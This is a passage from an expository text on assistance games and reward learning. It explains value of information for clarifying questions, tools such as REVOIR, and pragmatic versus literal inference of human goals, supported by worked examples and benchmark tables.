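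REVOIR, the assistant that weighs the value of each question, can't yet make the pie plan either. It estimates a question's value by assuming that it will act as soon as it has the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this estimate myopic because it looks no further ahead. They leave it to future research to mix questions freely with unfinished work, since that needs new ways to calculate the value of information efficiently.

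## Asking only the questions that matter to the task

Shah's second argument for assistance is about which questions an assistant asks. On TalkRL he imagined a household robot that has just started up and tries to learn its owner's reward function. It asks what time the owner likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour the owner would want the house painted, and then where the owner would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars.

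The robot would learn something about θ, the reward parameters, from each of these answers. But the owner may never paint the house and will almost certainly never need the hiding place. To leave such questions out, the robot has to predict what it will be doing. In reward learning, that prediction belongs to the acting module, which doesn't communicate with the module that asks the questions. Shah calls the alternative *relevance-aware active learning*. In active learning, the robot picks its questions instead of taking in whatever the human provides. A reward learner can do this too, but according to Shah, a single policy adds the ability to ask only about what bears on the robot's plans. If the robot later finds out that aliens are likely to land, it can ask about the hiding place then.

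Even when a question is worth asking today, it can be better to ask it later. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the owner will have the robot paint the house. The right colour is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. Four colours are equally likely, so the robot would earn 2.5 on average by guessing and 7.5 more if it knew the answer. Asking lowers the reward by 0.1. If the robot asks today, it gains 0.05 × 7.5 − 0.1 = 0.275 on average. If it waits until the owner decides to paint, it gains 0.05 × (7.5 − 0.1) = 0.37, because 19 times out of 20 it never has to ask. The robot should ask today only if it might not get the chance later.

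### Information gain and the value of information

Many systems choose their questions by *information gain*, the amount by which they expect an answer to reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

which gives a result in bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the current belief minus the average entropy after the answer. If the answer settles the matter completely, the gain is simply the current entropy.

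If four paint colours are equally likely, asking about the colour yields 2 bits of information. But if nobody is going to paint anything, the answer won't change what the robot does, so its value of information (the rise in expected reward from knowing it before choosing) is 0.

Now suppose the robot is baking a cake for a guest who has a nut allergy with probability 0.1. A cake with nuts is worth 10 if the guest has no allergy and −100 otherwise. A cake without nuts is worth 8 either way. Asking about the allergy yields only about 0.47 bits. If the robot doesn't ask, adding nuts has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it leaves them out and gets 8. If it asks, it can add nuts only if the guest has no allergy, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. The question is worth 1.8, and the robot should ask it if the burden of asking is smaller than that.

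The comparison becomes more striking when the probability of an allergy changes.

| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Paint colour, with no painting planned | 2 bits | 0 |
| Nut allergy, probability 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| Nut allergy, probability 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 1.8 |
| Nut allergy, probability 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 1.96 |

The two measures rank these questions in opposite orders. When an allergy is likely, the robot will probably have to leave out the nuts anyway, so the answer rarely improves the cake. The question is worth most when the probability of an allergy is 1 in 55, where the two cakes have equal expected value. Below that, the robot would add nuts if it didn't ask, and the value of the question falls towards zero along with the risk.

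Requiring the assistant to ask until it is, say, 95 per cent confident has the same weakness. A robot that is 98 per cent sure its guest has no allergy would not ask, even though the question is worth almost 2. With a much stricter threshold, the same robot would ask its guests many questions about napkins.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a language model two guessing games with different stakes. In one, the model had to identify an animal from a set of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The paper's method estimates the value of several possible questions, subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks the best one if the result is positive. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the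 mixed games, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

Over these games and two other tasks, recommending flights and shopping from vague instructions, the method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, even though the baselines' settings were tuned by hand for each case. Dong and colleagues describe the method as free of parameters, but someone still has to specify that getting a diagnosis right is worth ten times as much as getting an animal right, and how large the penalty for each question is. These numbers are part of the reward in an assistance game, and a designer who sets them wrongly will get an assistant that asks too much or too little.

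### Learning what the person would choose

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues partly achieve relevance with a separate learning module in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, although Shah's argument makes it sound as if only a single policy could. Their robot shows a person two possible behaviours, asks which is better and uses the answer to update its belief about the reward parameters. The standard method picks the pair with the highest information gain about those parameters.

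They call this wasteful because different parameters often lead to the same behaviour. If the owner will get coffee whether it is worth 10 or 12 to them, a question that distinguishes the two values may have a high information gain but doesn't help the robot decide what to do. The robot needs to learn θ only well enough to know how the owner would choose.

The designer therefore supplies a measure of agreement, f(θ, θ′), that is high when two sets of parameters lead to similar choices. The robot picks the question that maximises

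E over answers [ E over θ, θ′ [ f(θ, θ′) ] ]

where θ and θ′ are two independent draws from the belief it would hold after the answer. Once all the remaining possibilities agree with one another, further questions have no value, even if the robot is still unsure which one is correct. The standard method is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of the belief itself and every difference between parameters counts.

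The designer can also measure agreement on the situations the robot will face. In one experiment, the robot asked about the movements of one model of robot arm feeding a patient, but had to learn a reward for a different model. In another, it asked which of two comments on a Reddit forum about pets was better written, to learn a standard for judging comments about philosophy. A third used artificial data with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the target setting. In all three experiments, the rewards learned by the new method agreed with the true ones better than those learned by the standard method, by up to 85 per cent.

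Ellis and colleagues simulated all the human answers and scored the methods on the same measures of agreement that the new method was built to maximise. They also gave each method a fixed number of questions, so the experiments don't show whether the robot would stop asking at the right time. In their method, the designer does the job that Shah gives to the acting module. A robot whose designer listed only kitchen tasks would never ask an irrelevant question such as where to hide from aliens, but it also wouldn't ask if the answer became relevant.

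### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

REVOIR, the assistant by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this prediction for itself by simulating what it would do after each answer. In the version that answers ambiguous questions, a language model carries out every step:

1. It proposes five candidate intents, each a sentence describing something the user might have meant. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the belief.
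2. It drafts the answer it would give now and scores the draft against each intent. The average of these scores, weighted by the belief, is the expected reward of acting.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, which makes 25 simulated replies.
4. After each simulated reply, it updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average over replies is the value of acting after the question.
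5. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the result of step 4 the "value of information", or VoI. Their VoI is the total value of acting after the answer, whereas the usual definition counts only the increase over acting now. For the nut allergy, their VoI would be 9.8 and the usual one 1.8. The decision is the same, because REVOIR compares its VoI with the value of acting now, which is 8.

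A message carries no penalty until it exceeds the user's word budget. The penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget, enough to cancel out the value of a perfect answer. Users who don't mind reading and writing can set a larger budget and get more questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version called REIGN that differs only in its reward. It rewards the assistant for having a more concentrated belief instead of scoring the drafts, so the calculation becomes information gain minus costs. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of basing the reward on the task.

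REVOIR's calculation is approximate. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs that could follow a reply average out to the current belief, but this may not hold when a language model rescores its hypotheses after each reply. If the model becomes too confident after simulated replies, the calculation will overestimate the value of questions. Dong and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since a model restates its probabilities after each simulated reply.

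Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant has to buy a present and knows neither the right shirt size nor the right colour, with two equally likely options for each. The right shirt is worth 10, any other shirt 0 and a gift voucher 6. If the assistant learns only the size or only the colour, it still has an even chance of picking the wrong shirt. A shirt is then worth 5 on average, so it buys the voucher, as it would have done without asking. Either question alone is therefore worth 0, but asking both is worth 4 because the assistant can then buy the right shirt. An assistant that looks one question ahead never asks either, unless its options include asking both in a single message.

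### Corrections as a substitute for questions

A user who can correct a wrong answer gives the assistant another way to learn. One of the test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the 1947 film and 0.3 to the 1994 remake. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and each clarifying question or correction subtracts 0.1.

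Suppose an assistant has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question or a correction each subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, answering now is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the answer, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97, so the assistant should answer. Answering first is better in this case because the user has to make a correction only when the assistant is wrong, instead of answering a question every time. With these probabilities, it remains better as long as a correction subtracts less than 0.1/0.3, or about three times as much as a question.

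REVOIR uses the same calculation. To save computation, it assumes that the chance of a correction is one minus the probability of the most likely intent, which is 0.3 here.

A correction can replace a question only if the mistake does little harm before the user can correct it. If a guest reacts badly to a cake, the robot learns about the allergy too late to prevent the harm. The user must also notice the mistake. Someone who didn't know about the remake might accept an answer about the wrong film, whereas a question would have revealed that there were two.

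### What REVOIR gained in tests

The table gives the results on CondAmbigQA, the set of ambiguous questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 1. "Clarifications" is the total number of questions and corrections. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each step, without explicitly calculating costs or probabilities.

| Method | Questions (first answer final) | Score | Clarifications (user can correct) | Score |
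|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, vote over 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |

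REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. At its smallest budget, it scored almost as well as ReAct while asking half as many. The differences in score are small, on a scale where even a model that was given the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. The highest score with a final answer came from a vote over 20 ReAct samples, which used more than three times as much text as the REVOIR setting that used the most. The vote would be the best method if there were no penalty for asking questions, but REVOIR does better once each question lowers the score by more than 0.008 points.

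REIGN bases its questions only on its own uncertainty. With a large budget it asked nine questions, and the extra ones hardly improved its answers. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the rule of asking until confident came close to REVOIR's scores but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every budget. At the smallest budget, though, users made enough corrections that total clarifications rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

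Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, avoided both questions and corrections by answering several meanings of a question at once. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named five actors from five different productions. When it reasoned at more than the minimum level, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The grading didn't penalise length, so covering as many meanings as possible didn't lower the model's score. A user might be happy with a list of five actors, but this approach wouldn't work for an assistant that has to bake one cake.

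The next results come from ADAPT, the meal-preparation benchmark, and cover users whose preferences did not appear in the assistants' training or examples.

| Method | Questions | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 28.6% |
| STaR-GATE, trained to ask | 2.0 | 33.5% |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Always ask | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences | 2.0 | 33.0% |
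| REVOIR, separate preferences | 2.2 | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences and examples | 2.0 | 56.0% |
| Told all the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

For users who were among the examples, REVOIR's best figure was 58.8 per cent, against 44.1 per cent for Reflection-DPO.

The value-of-information rule can't account for all of this. In one version, REVOIR's belief covered six candidate lists of all the user's preferences, and without examples of other users it did no better than ReAct. Keeping a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the user wants non-dairy milk, improved the result by about 16 points, and adding examples improved it by another 6 or 7. The way the assistant represents its uncertainty evidently mattered at least as much as the rule for deciding when to ask. Two questions with examples also beat 22 questions without them, which suggests that a good prior can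 make most questions unnecessary.

To check the language model that played the user, nine people from the researchers' university read finished conversations from CondAmbigQA and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated one did, which would make corrections a less dependable substitute for questions. The nine people never talked to the assistant, so their judgements don't measure how annoying its questions would be.

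In another test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for this behaviour but still had the highest scores when its first answer was final. When the share of such replies rose as high as 90 per cent, ReAct's answers became noticeably worse, while those of REVOIR and REIGN stayed about as good.

### Asking without an explicit calculation

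REVOIR asks questions because its programmers built in a step that compares asking with acting. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) found that asking can also arise from training on a shared reward. They trained two agents together in small grid worlds. The principal, which stood in for the human, knew which kind of object to collect, but the assistant usually did not. Both earned 1 for collecting an object of the right kind and lost 1 for a wrong one. The agents had no language, and could only move and see what was nearby.

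In the experiment on questions, the world was a short L-shaped corridor with one object in it, and each agent saw only the cells next to it. The principal lost 0.1 for every move. In half of the games, the assistant could see for itself whether the object was the right kind, but the principal couldn't tell which games these were. This gave the principal a reason not to volunteer information that the assistant might not need.

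The agents settled on a routine in which an assistant that didn't know what to do asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The pair averaged 0.4, with 0.5 from the assistant's collecting and −0.1 from the principal's movement. If half the objects were the right kind, an assistant that never asked could have averaged only 0.25, because a guess would be worth 0 in the games where it didn't know.

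The theory of assistance games predicts this behaviour. The assistant asked only when it lacked the information, and only about the one thing it needed to know, and asking took only a little movement. But there were just eight possible games, and the agents had trained on all of them. The question's meaning was also a private convention between two agents that had learned together. Woodward and colleagues saw in another of their games that such conventions varied from one training run to the next, so a person might not recognise the question. Their test with ten people used a different game, in which the assistant learned by watching.

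Language models don't reliably ask questions when they should, even though they share a language with their users. *ClarifyMT-Bench*, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises it, found that ten models all asked too few questions, and that the problem got worse as conversations went on. *Noisy-ToolBench* gave models incomplete requests that required software tools, and the models tended to make up the missing details. *CLAMBER* found that models struggled to write good questions even when they had noticed the ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the trouble to training that mainly teaches models to answer. It argues that models fall back on safe, generic questions that reveal little unless they get an explicit signal that rewards reducing uncertainty.

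More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that other reasoning models, like GPT-5.4-mini, tend to ask less as their reasoning effort rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under every method. When it expected corrections, it asked almost none, except with REIGN. Asking less is sensible when mistakes may be corrected, but the model also asked very little when its first answer was final.

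Counting questions can't show whether a model asks too few, because some missing details don't matter. In experiments by Gulati and colleagues on MCP-Atlas, the set of short tasks with software tools, a missing goal halved the agents' success rate, and a missing data source lowered it from 57 to 33 per cent. But the agents succeeded 12 per cent of the time whether or not they were given a rule or limit that the result had to respect.

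Knowing such a rule therefore didn't help these agents on these tasks. The rules may still have mattered to the user. On a set of code repairs, knowing the rule raised success from 56 to 81 per cent. The agents probably failed most of the MCP-Atlas tasks in this group for other reasons, and asking doesn't help an assistant that will fail anyway.

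## Reading the human's actions as messages

People also show an assistant what they want by how they do a task. How much the assistant learns from an action depends on why it thinks the person chose that action. Someone who knows the assistant is still learning may choose an action partly to teach it what they want.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a goal that both routes reach equally well. A *literal* human thinks only about getting there, so they take either route with equal probability if the grass is allowed, and the pavement if it isn't. A *pedagogic* human also wants the robot to learn the rule, so they always walk on the grass when it is allowed.

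Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement.

| The robot assumes the human is | Chance of pavement if grass is forbidden | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Belief that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Pedagogic | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that makes the first assumption is a *literal* observer, and one that makes the second is *pragmatic*. The pragmatic robot learns more because it assumes the person avoided the grass on purpose. If the person was only walking to the goal, the robot's certainty is unjustified.

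In games where the robot also acts, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use these likelihoods:

literal human: P(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Q₀(s, a; θ))

pedagogic human: P(a | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β Q₂(s, b, a; θ))

Q₀ is the reward the human could earn by taking action a and then finishing the task alone. Q₂ is the reward the human and robot can expect together after a, if a literal robot with belief b interprets a and responds. The number β measures how reliably the human picks the best action. When β is zero, the human acts at random. As β grows, the human gets closer to always choosing the best action, with ties broken evenly at random. A literal robot uses the first expression in Bayes' rule, and a pragmatic robot uses the second.

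### A literal robot that the human can't redirect

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac apply this to a building task. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each has one more block to place, and the human goes first. The human wants either an L three blocks high or a squat shape two blocks high. The L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The squat shape needs both at the side. Each correct placement scores 1 and each wrong one scores -1.

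A literal human who wants the squat shape always places their block at the side. One who wants the L does so half the time, since both placements are equally good. If the robot's prior probability for the squat shape is b, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability the literal robot can give the squat shape after one action, even if it assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling. With a prior of 0.2, that probability rises only to 1/3. The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes an L. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want the L and adds its block at the side, which also completes an L.

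The same thing happens whenever the prior for the squat shape is below 1/3. The robot only has to start out more than two-thirds sure of the L, and a human who wants the squat shape can do nothing about it.

A ceiling exists whenever an action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose k actions are tied for best for the human's true goal and m for the alternative, and the m include all k. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). In the example, k is 1 and m is 2. If the two goals have the same best actions, the robot learns nothing, as when the human lays the first block of either shape. In a longer task, later actions could correct the literal robot's belief, but the example has no later actions.

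### How pragmatic inference removes the ceiling

A pedagogic human considers how a literal robot would respond to each placement. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that this robot usually picks the better action but sometimes makes a mistake. With a prior of 0.2 and the noise level they use in most examples, when the human places a block at the side, the robot places another there 34 per cent of the time. When the human places a block on top, the robot adds another on top only 12 per cent of the time, because the first block has convinced it that the human wants the L. These probabilities give the human the following expected rewards.

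| Human's placement | Human wants the squat shape | Human wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

To a human working alone, the two placements were equally good for the L. Now the top is better, because it makes the robot less likely to spoil the L. The side is still better for the squat shape. A pragmatic robot expects the human to reason like this, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the human wants the squat shape and completes that shape. If the human is perfectly reliable, this works for any prior other than 0 or 1.

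The robot may stay unsure when the human is less reliable. At β = 5 its belief in the squat shape rises from 0.2 to 0.71, but at β = 1 it rises only to 0.31, and the robot builds the L. The robot starts out believing the L is four times as likely as the squat shape, so it switches to the squat shape only if people who want that shape are more than four times as likely to use the side as people who want the L.

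The result also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. A literal robot that never made mistakes would build the L whatever the human did, so the human would have no reason to prefer either placement. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the human's preference between the placements shrinks exponentially for priors below 1/3, so the human must be sensitive to smaller and smaller differences. A designer can't control how sensitive a real person is, only how noisy the imagined robot is.

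Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculating both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and levels of human reliability. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty, even from a prior of 0.01. The test involved no human participants, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people would use the top and the side this way.

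### When one action is enough

The human can reveal the goal in a single action if two conditions hold. First, the actions a pedagogic human would choose for each goal must be ones they would choose for no other goal. This requires at least as many actions as goals, so two placements couldn't distinguish three shapes. Second, after the signal, the human and robot must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. This holds in the building task, since placing the first block on top doesn't make the L any worse.

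Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game that meets both conditions *action-separable*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game fails both, because the human has only three options for a continuous range of goals, and some humans have to give up a little reward on their own turn to teach the robot. The conditions also apply to a particular moment in a game. For example, the building task doesn't meet them before the first block, when the human has nothing informative to do.

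QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will end after the next step. This is true in an action-separable game, because the human's next action reveals the goal. The robot can therefore calculate the exact value of each action by assuming that both players will know the goal from the next step onwards. The resulting pair of policies is optimal for the rest of the game, because it earns as much reward as a team that knew the goal from the start, and no pair can do better.

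This greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a procedure that checks the two conditions and lists the signals for each goal. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. If two goals share a signal, the procedure reports that the method doesn't apply. They leave it to future research to handle games in which an action only narrows down the goals.

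### Solving games that take several steps

In longer games, the human may have to consider a robot that already expects to be taught. The robot then has to consider that human, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid the endless regress by looking for a pair of behaviours that are consistent with each other:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

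b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ)

The first line describes a human who prefers actions with a higher value, and the second is the robot's Bayesian update. Q includes the effect of the human's action on the robot's next belief, b′, so each line depends on the other. Fisac and colleagues solve them together, working backwards from the last step of the game. They assume that the human can tell at least roughly what the robot currently believes.

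One experiment used a simulated kitchen where the human and robot earned a reward only for cooking the right recipe. Only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the human couldn't make every dish alone. In one example, the human wanted soup but the robot thought they wanted salad. When the human waited, a literal robot learned too little from this to make the soup. The pragmatic robot reasoned that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switched to soup.

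With four equally likely recipes, the success rates were as follows.

| Simulated human | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching made little difference when the human was very unreliable but more than doubled the success rate at β = 5. Both the human and the robot changed between the columns, so these figures don't separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of the robot expecting it.

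Fisac and colleagues also point out that a game can have several consistent pairs. A human might press a red button to get the robot to fetch a red object and a blue button for a blue one. The reverse works just as well if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the more obvious convention, but the equations alone don't give the robot this tendency.

Planning for such a human used to take a lot of computation. At each step of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original method, the imaginary coordinator has to consider |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the robot. If the human and the robot each have three actions and there are six recipes, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations.

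Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to consider only the robot's three actions. When a planner works backwards, it already knows how each candidate plan for the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can work out directly what they would do:

V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over aᴴ of E[ V′(s′, θ) ]

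V′ is the value of the rest of the plan, including the robot's reply to aᴴ. The planner no longer has to try every rule for the human, because taking this maximum gives the best one. Malik and colleagues prove that the robot's plan remains optimal. To model people who make mistakes, the planner can replace the maximum with an average over the actions they are likely to take.

In a cooking game with two ingredients, the time to find the best plan fell sharply.

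| Recipes | Original method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The same idea, combined with an approximate planner, handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states. Planning is still hard in general, because the method removes only the difficulty that came from the human's rules.

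In the solutions, doing nothing can again be a message. Suppose soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, while a sandwich takes one meat and two bread. The robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, while one who wants a sandwich waits, because the only useful ingredient to add is bread, which the soup also needs. Waiting wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich.

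### Instructions and descriptions

The same reasoning applies to language. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" usually concludes that the speaker didn't eat them all, because a speaker who had would have said so. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a pragmatic listener that infers rewards from what people say.

In their task, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms whose value depends on their colour and texture. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. The guide sees only the first patch of mushrooms, but the tourist may go on to others alone. For a tourist who visits H patches, the guide's utility for a message u is

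U(u) = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

The model assumes that the guide prefers messages with higher utility, calculated for a tourist who takes them literally. Instructions are best when H is 1. Descriptions become better as H grows, because they still apply when the recommended mushroom isn't there.

A literal tourist follows an instruction if they can and otherwise chooses at random. A pragmatic tourist asks which rewards would have made this message the best one to send:

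P(rewards | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | rewards, s, H) × P(rewards)

The tourist can then learn something about spots and redness in general from an instruction to take a spotted red mushroom. If the tourist doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking (H), they can infer that too. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only about the visible patch, while a description suggests that the guide was thinking further ahead.

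Sumers and colleagues collected 2,772 messages from 99 people acting as guides. They calculated how much each simulated tourist would earn on average over all possible patches after one message.

| How the tourist interprets the message | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the true H | 0.93 |
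| Pragmatically, inferring H | 0.94 |

Inferring H worked slightly better than knowing it, evidently because people didn't follow the model exactly even when the experimenters had set H for them. Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions, where it added 0.42 to the reward on average. With descriptions, it lowered the reward by 0.07. In the model, guides exaggerate if that helps the tourist, so a pragmatic tourist who hears that spots are worth 1 suspects that they may be worth 2. The literal reading worked better for descriptions because the participants almost always told the truth.

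The risk was greater in simulations for a companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022). When the guide cared only about the visible patch but the tourist assumed a longer horizon, the tourist generalised too far and did worse than one who took the guide's words literally. Tourists who inferred the guide's horizon avoided this loss.

### When the person isn't teaching

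Milli and Dragan make a general objection to pragmatic robots, which is that they lose more than literal robots do when they are wrong about the human. Let U be the joint reward, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robots. In any game with a shared reward,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof combines three inequalities. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with that human as the literal robot does. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so it does at least as well with that human as the pragmatic robot does. The last two inequalities imply that interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a literal human as a teacher.

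When the prior for the squat shape is 0.2 and neither humans nor robots make mistakes, the average rewards in the building task, for example, are as follows:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The literal robot always builds the L, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for every human who teaches. But half the literal humans who want the L put their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds them the squat shape instead.

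Milli and Dragan also tested their argument on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, past tiles of three colours. Stepping on a given colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned points from a learner who would see their demonstration, so they had a reason to teach. The robots had to guess the correct reward function.

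As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when people were trying to teach, which the theory doesn't predict. This second difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot showed no sign of the advantage the theory predicts, even though it used an established model of teaching with settings chosen to suit these demonstrations.

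One reason may be that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70 per cent of the people who had a reason to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. That was still better than the literal robot's accuracy, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways. A pragmatic robot designed for a mixture of literal and pedagogic actions did no better, even though the mixed model predicted people's behaviour much more accurately.

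Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better but be worse for inferring their goals. They prove it with nine invented demonstrations, three for goal A and six for goal B. One demonstration appears once for A and twice for B, which is a third of the time for each. If the robot's model has these exact frequencies, that demonstration doesn't help it tell the goals apart. A less accurate model that associates the demonstration more strongly with B leads to better guesses. This works here because the robot gives both goals the same prior when B is twice as common, and the model's error compensates for the wrong prior. With the right prior, the accurate model would do just as well.

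Malik and colleagues' simulations suggest that the human's teaching can matter more than the robot's expectation of it. The simulations used a game with four recipes and paired each kind of human with robots whose plans assumed each kind. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe. "Noisy" humans are more likely to choose better actions than worse ones, but they make mistakes.

| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
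|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational literal human | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal human | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

A robot that expected a rational literal human did as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots did. With noisy literal humans, wrongly expecting a teacher lowered success from 48 per cent to 41 or 36 per cent. The 74 per cent in the third row is probably due to chance, because no robot can do better on average than the best response to the human it is working with.

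Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This holds in the building task. When the prior is below 1/3, a literal robot builds the L whatever the human does, while a pragmatic robot lets the human choose. Someone who wants the squat shape gets it even if they have never thought about teaching.

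But the reply doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking. Control over the robot helps people only if they know how it will respond to their actions, and literal humans who want the L sometimes give the wrong signal by accident. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof covers only action-separable games, so their claim about pragmatic robots in general is still a conjecture. Milli and Dragan's theorem covers every game with a shared reward, but it doesn't establish which robot is better for a mixed population. Their experiment measured how well robots guessed a reward function from finished demonstrations. The participants never saw the robot respond, so they couldn't adjust to it.

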